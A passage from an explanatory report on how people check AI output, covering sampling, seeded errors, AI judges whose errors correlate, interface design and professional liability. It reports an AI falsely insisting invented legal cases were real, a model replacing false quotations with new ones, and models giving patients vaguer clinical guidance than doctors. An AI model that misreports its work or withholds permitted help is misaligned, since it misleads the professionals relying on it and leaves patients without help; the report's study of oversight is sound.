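Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Doctors' notes from visits with and without the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable, and the researchers detected no change in diagnosis, test orders or treatment. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would handle a bad one. Researchers can't test that by planting dangerous advice in the care of real patients.

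### Using an AI tool for a second opinion

None of these studies tested the following procedure as a whole, but it uses what they found.

1. Read the case and write down your answer, your main reason, and what would change your mind. One line is enough for a routine decision.
2. Give the AI the facts without your answer, and without hinting at the answer you prefer.
3. If the AI disagrees, find the fact on which the two answers depend. Check it by examining the patient, ordering a test or going back to the record.
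4. If the AI cites a source, ask whether the passage would settle the disagreement for this patient. A passage on the same subject is not enough.
5. If the AI agrees, consider what neither of you knew. Both answers may rest on the same incomplete history.
6. Write down whether you changed your answer and why. "The AI suggested it" is not a reason.

For the woman with pneumonia, the doctor might write "leave the tablet off, recheck blood pressure in a week, restart if it's high". The AI recommends restarting now. Which plan is better depends on the woman's blood pressure, so the doctor looks at the last three days of readings. If they are still low, the doctor can reject the advice without having to decide whether the AI is generally the better judge. If they have been high since yesterday, the doctor has a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on how confident the AI sounded.

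### What is missing for lawyers

All these experiments tested health professionals, so they don't show how often a lawyer abandons a sound assessment because an AI tool disagrees, or how often she rejects good advice. They also don't show whether she should see the AI's answer before or after forming her own.

The finding about citations seems the most likely to carry over to law. The legal equivalent of CORA's misleading passages is a real case on the right subject that doesn't decide the point, and lawyers already file briefs that misdescribe real cases. Lawyers might be less vulnerable because they routinely prepare the other side's argument, and many have days to think about a question, while the physicians in these studies answered in minutes. But a lawyer who wants her client to win may welcome AI advice that he will.

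An experiment with lawyers would be harder to mark than the medical studies, which used exam answers or the agreed view of experts, because good lawyers can disagree about a case even after a court has decided it. Researchers could start with narrower questions, such as whether a claim is out of time on given facts, and use only those on which a panel of senior lawyers agrees. Each participant would answer first and then read an AI memo. Some memos would contain a planted error. Of these, some would cite a real case that is close but not decisive, and others would cite nothing, to separate the effect of citations from that of the advice itself.

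## Checking more output than anyone can read

The tenant's lawyer can read her whole brief, but some jobs involve too much material for anyone to read in full, such as when software sorts a million emails for a lawsuit, an AI tool extracts the rent from 5,000 leases, programmers produce three times as much code as before, or a newsroom turns one article into a version for every kind of reader. In these cases, the people responsible can read a random sample, run automatic tests or rules over everything, or have a second AI judge the first one's work.

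| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Roughly how common errors are in the whole batch | Most individual errors |
| Automatic tests and rules | Breaches of a rule that somebody wrote down, such as figures that don't add up | Errors that break no rule |
| AI judge | Many errors of meaning, if it has the source to compare | Mistakes that it shares with the AI that wrote the text |

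### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company came close to the goal only after ten months.

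By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the data can't show how many.

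Quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures do not capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to track the code that people no longer read.

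### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that document-review software sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant to a lawsuit. A lawyer picks 300 of them at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. Some relevant documents could still be in the pile. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all irrelevant is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is very close to:

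upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean documents the limit is 1%, so as many as 1,000 relevant documents could remain. The limit is about 10% for a clean sample of 30 and 0.1% for one of 3,000. The size of the pile hardly affects these percentages as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Whether 1,000 missed documents would be acceptable depends partly on how many relevant documents the software found. If it correctly marked 10,000, it found at least about 91% of the relevant documents. If it correctly marked only 500, it may have missed twice as many as it found. One missed document could also be the email that decides the case, and the sample would probably not contain it.

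The sample has to be random, so the checker can't just take the first 300 documents in a folder. Errors also tend to cluster. An extraction tool might read typed leases perfectly but fail on scanned ones, so it makes sense to sample the scanned leases separately. To get a 1% limit for scanned leases alone, the checker needs 300 clean results from them. She would learn less from checking ten figures in each of 30 leases than one figure in each of 300, because one bad scan can spoil all ten.

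Finding one error in the sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the reader catches every error in the sample. If she catches only 75% of errors, the upper limit after finding none in 300 is about 1.3%.

Sampling is a poor choice when one error can do serious harm. The brief in *Flycatcher* had 60 citations, 14 of them invented. If only one had been invented, a lawyer who checked six at random would have missed it 90% of the time, and she would have had to check 57 for a 95% chance of finding it. Even with 14 invented, all six citations she checked would be real about 19% of the time (46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56 × 41/55).

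### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

A sample shows how many errors the reviewers found, but a manager also needs to know how many they missed. The manager can estimate this by adding known errors, called seeded errors, to the material before the reviewers see it.

Suppose a team is checking figures that an AI tool extracted from leases. A colleague changes 24 correct figures in a copy of the data and keeps a list. The reviewers find 18 of the 24, a detection rate of 75%, along with 30 real errors. If they also found 75% of the real errors, the data contained about 40 (30 ÷ 0.75), and they missed about 10.

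The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, which often isn't true. A rent of $15,000 that should be $1,500 is easy to notice, whereas a deposit entered as the rent can look normal. If the reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there were 60, and they missed 30. The best planted errors are therefore copies of mistakes the tool has made before, including omissions, in about the same proportions.

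With only 24 planted errors, the estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to 88%, so checkers could have missed between about 4 and 24 real errors. Planting more errors would narrow that range, but it would also make errors unusually common in the test, which can affect how well people look for them. Whoever plants the errors must also make sure none of them reach the finished work.

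### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it rarely appears. Most of the research uses images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, become less willing to report a target, and decide more quickly that there isn't one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the problem also affects radiologists and airport screeners, so professional training doesn't remove it.

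A second reader may not help much if both readers tend to make the same mistake. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students seemed to do slightly worse than one student. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but the students were slightly more likely to be wrong about the cancerous cells.

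Epping and colleagues then tried a remedy with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. The app mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had labelled those correctly. In the other images, the share of cells that were cancerous stayed at 20%. Users missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half of the known-answer cells were cancerous than when 20% were, but they also raised more false alarms.

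*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they again increased false alarms. But planting test cases isn't always the best use of people's time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

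Reading a contract differs from scanning an X-ray, so these effects may be larger or smaller for text, though they probably run in the same direction. A reviewer who has read 200 correct summaries has good reason to read the next one faster, and as AI tools improve, the remaining errors may become harder to notice. A test with many planted errors could make reviewers look more accurate than they normally are. Planting a few at a time over several weeks should give a more realistic result.

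### Automatic tests and rules

A program can apply the same rule to every item. For the leases, it can check that the extracted rent appears somewhere in the document, that twelve monthly payments add up to the annual rent, and that the end date comes after the start date. For software, a test runs the code and compares the result with the one the programmer expects.

But the first of those checks won't catch a deposit entered as the rent, because the figure does appear in the lease. Software tests can miss errors in a similar way. If a shop gives a discount on orders of $100 or more, tests with orders of $50 and $150 will pass even if the code wrongly refuses the discount at exactly $100. If the same AI writes the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

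People can also choose checks that are too general. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a specific fault.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. It checks drafts using exact rules and a looser comparison of meaning. The rules compare dates, identifiers and quantities in the draft directly with the source, and accept 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For ordinary sentences, the system measures how close the meaning is to something in the source.

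The system detected over 83% of hallucinated details such as dates and numbers, and 72% of invented statements. Even for an exact comparison, the software first has to find the number in a sentence and work out what it refers to, which may explain some of the misses. Similarity is a weaker test because sentences with different meanings can be worded almost identically. For example, "The pump failed before the fall" and "The pump failed after the fall" differ by one word, but the order of events could decide who pays.

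HAIMEDA also checks the assessor's input before the AI writes anything. For example, if the input contains a safety-critical term, a rule can require the assessor to enter how the device failed and its risk category. Such rules can catch an omission only if somebody has decided in advance what the input must include.

### Asking a second AI to judge

An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's output and decides whether it is acceptable. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one on 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians first assessed each exchange independently and settled any disagreements, with a third physician if necessary. They judged 357 responses incorrect, including incomplete answers and unnecessary emergency warnings.

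The judge flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect responses and missed 35. It also wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones. If a clinic's physicians read only the flagged responses, they would read 29% of the total and see 90% of the incorrect ones. About 4% of the unread responses would be incorrect, compared with 28% of all responses before the judge sorted them. This would save a lot of reading, but a patient could be harmed if one of the 35 missed responses wrongly advised them to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation.

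With a better assistant, a larger share of the judge's flags would be wrong. If only 100 of 10,000 responses were incorrect and the judge were just as accurate, it would flag about 90 of them along with more than 500 correct ones. Physicians would read about six good responses for every bad one, and might start to treat the flags as false alarms.

The judge in this study received passages from approved clinical guidance, including material the assistant hadn't retrieved, and detailed instructions based on the physicians' criteria. Two other studies suggest that this kind of evidence matters a great deal.

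In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts containing planted errors against companies' financial statements. Each lookup showed it one line of a statement, and nine lookups covered every line. The table shows the share of planted errors it caught, with 25 faulty drafts at each level.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
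| 9 | 100% |

When allowed one lookup, the model chose to check the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Without access to the statement, it caught no errors. Anyone buying an AI checker should ask what it compares the text with and whether it opens the source every time.

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, found something similar for judgements that can't be looked up directly. They had an AI judge rate the steps an AI agent took towards a diagnosis in 5,000 partly completed cases. The ratings reliably separated correct cases from incorrect ones when the judge had the relevant clinical guideline, but not when it relied on its own knowledge alone.

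### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful as a judge if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the judge accepts 5% of false claims. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 25 false claims get through. But if the judge shares half of the first model's mistakes, it will accept at least 250. A test with errors that a person planted could miss this problem, because the judge may reject those errors and still accept the model's own. It's better to test a judge on real errors from the AI it will be checking.

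A panel of AI judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

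All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened less than once. The following formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6.

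The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those errors are debatable because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with ten judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed.

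A model can still catch errors in output from the same model. In the Mayo Clinic test, the assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge caught most of the errors, probably because it could compare the responses with the clinical guidance.

### One article in many versions

Newsrooms can now use AI to rewrite an article for teenagers, radio listeners or people still learning the language. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals about this and other uses. One manager said journalists could not read all of "a thousand versions".

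The researchers also had four models adapt 12 published articles for five audiences under each of two instructions, which produced 480 versions. No omission changed an article's main idea. But a researcher and a journalist marked the two to four facts in each article that readers most needed, and the models kept only 71% to 80% of these on average. Telling a model to preserve the facts and balance of the original raised the share it kept by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

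The versions were short, about 120 to 180 words in English and German, so they couldn't include everything, but some of the omissions were poor choices. One German article described a policy of turning empty buildings into affordable housing. A version for young readers left out that safety requirements would still apply, while a version for people with intermediate German mentioned this.

For each version, a small language model checked whether the marked facts were still there. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 103 judgements. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 103 judgements to choose the checker's setting. Agreement at the original setting was 88%.

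A newsroom could copy this method with fairly little work. An editor marks the essential facts once, when approving the original article, and the checker looks for them in every version. The editor then reads the versions that seem to lack one. This check won't catch an invented quotation or a loaded word, so the editor should also read a random sample of the versions that passed.

That last sample is easy to drop when people are busy, but it is the only part of the arrangement that can reveal a kind of error nobody expected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tests the effect of dropping it in a simulation of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When reviewers read only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. When reviewers also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases,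 25 met it with an AI that flagged only 60% of those errors. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the difference arises because even a better detector can't flag a type of error it isn't designed to detect.

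## What an interface must give the person who checks

If her AI tool links the claim to the right paragraph of the opinion, the tenant's lawyer can check her draft's claim about *Osei v. Brandt* in a few minutes. If the tool gives only the case name, she has to find the opinion and read most of it. The interface changes how long the check takes, and busy people skip slow checks. Lawyers, doctors and researchers need many of the same features, though with different settings.

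### What three frameworks ask for

The best-known advice on AI from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, is a set of general guidelines that Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. According to *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026), the guidelines emphasise timing, transparency and user control. A drafting tool that followed them might offer help at a convenient moment, make its limits clear and let the user overrule it. But the guidelines do not cover how to enforce a review when a system works in several stages, so a hospital could follow them and still send out a letter that nobody had read. Each field also has to decide which limits its users need to know about.

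Researchers also build tools that help people audit AI output, which some call co-audit tools. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) mentions several designs, including one organised around warning, verifying and auditing, and notes that they often improve error detection or speed. Such a tool needs something to compare the output with, and this differs by field. A spreadsheet tool can recalculate a total, but a tool for hospital letters needs the patient's chart.

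Jerry and colleagues propose a third approach, oversight-by-design, which builds human review into the system's design. Their example is a system that writes medication instructions in plain language, including for patients with cognitive disabilities or low vision. Automatic checks score each draft on whether it is readable, keeps the meaning of the source and gets the facts right. If a score is too low, a dose contradicts the medication data or a safety warning is missing, a person has to review the text before the system releases it. The system records what triggered the review, which passage it concerned and what kind of reviewer has to resolve the problem. Other staff watch the totals from these records over time and change the rules if, say, mismatched doses become more common.

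In this design, the scores are used only to decide when a person should review the text, not whether the text is right. That seems wise, but Jerry and colleagues present a working design without a user study, so it isn't clear whether the thresholds would trigger reviews at the right times. A hospital would have to set the thresholds and choose the reviewers. The review screen also has to be accessible so that a reviewer with low vision can read the text she is checking.

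### A shared core with local settings

These frameworks give fairly little guidance on what a checker should see beside a particular sentence. Karnatak and colleagues go further in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, the paper that objected to judging reliance only by its results. They argue that reliance is warranted when the user has adequate grounds for it, and that a system must help provide those grounds by making its limits clear, letting users inspect and challenge the basis of an answer, and not discounting what some groups of people know. Doing well on one of these doesn't make up for failing on another, so a tool that makes its limits clear is still little help to a lawyer who can't open the case it cites.

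Combining these ideas with the errors in earlier sections gives six features that every field seems to need. The evidence is much stronger for some features than for others.

| Feature | What the checker can do with it | What each field must set |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each claim to a passage | Compare the claim with the source's own words | Which sources count: the official opinion, the chart and recording, or the original paper |
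| A visible difference between retrieved and generated text | See which words the model wrote | What the tool must copy exactly, such as quotations, doses or contract terms |
| Signals of doubt | Decide what to check first | What triggers a signal, and how many false alarms people will tolerate |
| A way to abstain | Learn that the tool found no support | When the system must stop, and where it sends the user next |
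| Easy correction | Fix an error everywhere it appears | Who may change what, and which changes need a second check |
| A record of changes | Compare the first draft with the final text | What to keep, for how long, and who may see it |

Distinguishing copied text from generated text would have helped the lawyer in *Brooks*, who asked Claude to correct false quotations and got new false ones. A tool can copy quotations straight from the opinion and shade them, so that an invented quotation stands out because it has no shading. The shading wouldn't show whether a copied quotation was fair.

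In their discussion of *Mata v. Avianca*, Karnatak and colleagues recommend separating the two kinds of text. A lawyer in that case asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, and it answered that they were. A better tool would show that it had found no such cases every time he asked.

Errors should be easy to correct, because a draft often repeats the same fact in several places. When a doctor changes a dose, the tool can show her every other mention of the drug. The correction should also reach whoever maintains the tool, since the same mistake may appear in the next patient's letter.

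### Should the tool show a passage or an explanation?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They recruited 162 Americans online and gave them three articles about threatened animals, with five AI answers about each. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had asked the model to make some answers plausible but incorrect, and on average 30% were wrong.

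One group could open the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw an explanation from an AI model but couldn't open the article.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
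| Answers accepted (ideally about 70%) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Accepting a correct answer raises both acceptance and accuracy, while accepting a wrong one raises only acceptance. With 30% of answers wrong, this gives:

share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

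For the explanation group, that is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. These estimates are rough because 30% was only an average. Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either other group.

The overall accuracy figures don't show this problem, since the differences between them could be due to chance. People who saw explanations approved nearly everything, which gives high accuracy when most answers are correct. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would have the highest overall accuracy, about 95%, while still missing 60% of the errors.

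The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but instructed that AI to justify it. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead. An AI told to look for errors would probably have done better, and the model was fairly small. Still, many products generate an answer and then a reason for it, so the test isn't unrealistic.

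The three paragraphs were a good compromise for short facts. For lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with the paragraphs than with the whole article, though the difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary should. People who saw the paragraphs also rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because they couldn't find enough support.

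It therefore makes sense for a link to open the full document at the relevant passage, so the checker can keep reading. A lawyer needs the paragraphs around a quotation, and a doctor needs the rest of the chart to notice an allergy that was left out. Even a well-chosen passage can mislead, as happened with the dermatologists who abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

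The participants weren't professionals. The analysis also left out articles whose supporting material they hadn't opened, and in an office, some people would never open it.

### When the system should stop

AVA, an AI research assistant from the World Bank, answers policy questions from a library of the bank's reports. Each factual claim has a page-level citation that opens the source with the passage highlighted. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system decides whether to answer. A checking model measures coverage, the share of the draft's claims that the documents directly support, and agreement, how consistent the sources are. If either is too low, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests another way to ask.

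More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a trial of AVA between May and August 2025. At first, the library held about 50 reports and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July, AVA declined fewer than 10%. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak and colleagues report that users first took the refusals as a sign that the system couldn't do much, but later read them as caution about the evidence.

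The evidence for this change isn't very strong. It comes largely from interviews with 20 people who had agreed to a follow-up, and two of them still saw refusals as a limitation. One said that if AVA kept refusing, they would "just go and use Google". Others found a refusal useful because it pointed to a gap in the research. But it seems reasonable that people will respect a refusal more when most of their questions get an answer, so doctors may learn to ignore the tool if their hospital starts with a nearly empty library.

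The interviewees liked the citations even more. Seventeen of the 20 gave them the top rating for usefulness, and none reported finding a citation that didn't match its claim. But they mostly opened citations for claims that were surprising or contained numbers, so they could have missed errors in ordinary-looking claims. Being offered access to AVA also made no clear difference to how much time people said AI saved them. People who used it more than once reported larger savings than one-time users, but the estimate was uncertain, and people who found it helpful were more likely to return.

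AVA's rule wouldn't suit every field. Disagreement between sources may be a good reason for a policy tool to withhold an answer, but a lawyer needs to see both decisions when two courts disagree. Her tool should stop if it can't find a case she is about to cite. If the chart and the prescription give different doses, a tool that drafts discharge letters should leave the dose blank and ask the doctor which is right.

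Refusing can also cause harm. Karnatak and colleagues describe *IatroBench*, a 2026 test in which AI models received the same clinical problems from a patient and from a doctor. The models generally gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a medicine safely, while a patient with the same problem got a general suggestion to see a professional. When a system refuses, the interface should therefore show whether it lacks evidence or is following a rule against answering. A doctor can look for more evidence if that is what's missing, but needs another source or a different tool if a rule blocked the answer.

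### Confidence scores and warnings

Many people would like a chatbot to tell them how sure it is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such signals help. The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, interviewed eight young AI users, surveyed 1,000 American adults and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees agreed that confidence information would be useful but disagreed about what it meant. Some thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance of being right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

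In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. Some screenshots also showed a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Among people who saw a confidence signal, ratings averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so the signal and correctness had about the same small effect. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a clear difference to their trust.

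The study shows that a meaningless signal can sway people and that they don't agree on what a percentage means. It doesn't show that an accurate confidence score would be useless. The researchers showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the signals carried no information. Participants also couldn't click anything and had no decision to make. Professionals who see the same score every day might learn to interpret it, but only if it's reliable.

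Karnatak and colleagues recommend signals from the evidence, such as how well the search results match the question, rather than the model's stated confidence. That confidence is often high whether or not the model is right. "This case is not in the database" is more useful to a lawyer than "70% confident" because she can confirm it and knows what to do next.

Even good signals have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. Each field has to decide which mistake is worse. A false alarm about an allergy takes up a minute of a doctor's time, but if she gets dozens a day, she may start to ignore the alarm.

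General warnings give the checker even less usable information. Kelley and colleagues, at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent already thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Participants marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample messages. "Verify the results" got about four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" got only 1.5. Participants generally liked guidance on checking more than warnings, and some wanted the guidance to be more specific.

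The survey measured what people liked, not what made them check, and an irritating warning might lead to more checking than a pleasant reminder. Google also has an interest in finding that people dislike hearing about its products' mistakes. But the respondents' objection was reasonable, because a warning that appears under every answer can't help anyone choose which answer to check.

About 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Some of them, 11% of the total, checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this misses errors that look normal. A better message would name the item and the check, such as "Compare this dose with today's prescription", and link to the prescription.

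### Features that slow people down

Some interfaces have features that deliberately make it harder to accept an AI answer. Researchers call many of these features cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before they act. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

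*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several designs. One makes users decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Another makes programmers type over AI-written code line by line, and a third makes them answer questions about the code before they can use it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing tool that unlocks more AI functions as the user works on the task.

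These features can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but people often find the most effective ones frustrating. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, found that the people who most needed slowing down were the least willing to accept it. One participant who had copied the AI's text word for word rejected the idea outright. A bad idea does little harm in design, so a doctor might accept more inconvenience to avoid a wrong dose, but she might also find a way around these features.

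Requiring a reason has some experimental support. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify adopting AI suggestions for their academic writing. In a randomised comparison, this made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. But some gave superficial reasons, as many users will if the interface accepts answers like "looks fine", and others didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

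If writing a reason takes 20 seconds, a doctor who signs 40 drafts a day spends about 13 more minutes on them. Those 20 seconds would use up about half of the roughly 40 seconds that an AI scribe may save per visit.

Forced comparison, in which the user must look at the source beside the claim before accepting it, takes longer. With three paragraphs, people in Irons and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds per answer. At that rate, checking the 18 or so claims in an average answer from the best legal tool that Das and colleagues tested would take about ten minutes. The real figure would probably be higher, because legal passages are harder to read than articles about animals. But the user spends this time checking, whereas she can write a reason without opening the source.

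Karnatak and colleagues propose calibrated friction, which means that accepting an output takes more effort when relying on it is riskier. The lawyer might accept a change of wording with one click but have to open *Osei* before accepting a claim about what the court decided. The doctor might have to check a changed dose against the prescription but not have to check a greeting. An interruption that makes someone look again at a misleading confidence score or citation could make the error more convincing.

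### Who should bear the cost of checking?

If an AI tool doesn't cite sources or indicate uncertainty, the user must do all the verification. Karnatak and colleagues argue that this burden is unequal because professionals differ in time, expertise, institutional support and access to authoritative databases. A lawyer at a large firm can ask a librarian to check a citation in Westlaw, but a lawyer who practises alone may have no subscription and a hearing the next morning, so the same invented case is a greater danger to her.

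Professionals don't have to use the tool, and they can't pass their duty to it. Karnatak and colleagues accept that a system's failings don't reduce a lawyer's responsibility for what she files. A client is usually even less able to check the brief and is paying the lawyer to do so. Judge Failla rejected Steven Feldman's lack of access to a research service as an excuse.

The lawyer must answer for the brief, as the reply says, but that doesn't justify a tool that makes checking needlessly hard. Her duty is the same whether a check takes one minute or thirty, and the vendor can most easily shorten that time. Holding her responsible may even weaken the vendor's incentive to make checking faster, since she bears the consequences of a mistake.

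Professional duty also doesn't cover people who represent themselves in court, and they account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. They have to answer to the court for what they file, but they have no professional training and often no access to a legal database, so many of them can't verify everything, even though they should.

A company that sells a legal research tool could include the text of every case the tool cites, so that users wouldn't need a second subscription to check its answers. If the company can't provide the text, the tool should mark the case as unverified or leave it out. Providing the text would cost the company money, and leaving cases out would make some answers shorter.

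## Who must check, who signs and what record is kept

The tenant's lawyer drafts, checks and signs her own brief, so she is clearly responsible for it. In a larger firm, one lawyer might draft the brief, two others revise it and a fourth sign it. Most fields have rules that make at least one of these people responsible for the result, but the rules often don't specify what that person must do before signing.

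### Duties in different fields

Rules vary between countries and even between judges, so the table gives examples. The rows on courts and audit describe American federal rules. The row on clinicians describes Texas and California law, and the row on journalism describes EU law.

| Field | Who must check | Who is liable | Must anyone disclose AI use? | Proof of checking | Who can punish a failure |
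|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Every lawyer who signs the filing | Each signer and usually the firm | Only if the court or judge requires it | The signature; some judges also want a certificate | The judge and the state bar |
| Clinicians | The clinician who uses the output or signs the record | The clinician and often the employer | In Texas, for AI used in diagnosis; in California, for messages that no clinician has reviewed | The signed record | The licensing board, the state and the civil courts |
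| Medical-device makers | The maker, before sale | The maker | The instructions must explain the device's purpose and limits | Test results and design records | Device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Journalism | The editor, by professional custom | The publisher and often the journalist | Yes, for text on matters of public interest, unless someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility | None specified | National regulators for labelling; the civil courts for libel |
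| Audit | The audit team, its lead partner and a separate reviewer | The firm and the lead partner | No specific rule | Who did the work, who reviewed it and when, kept for seven years | The audit regulator and the Securities and Exchange Commission |

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule for courts. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes the law supports its arguments or that there is a reasonable case for changing the law. Her firm normally shares responsibility for a breach. The AI guidelines of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma (2026) list possible consequences, including striking the filing, a fine and referral to a disciplinary body. Bar associations also publish guidance. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) mentions a Washington State Bar opinion, which is only advisory,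 on competent AI use and honesty towards courts.

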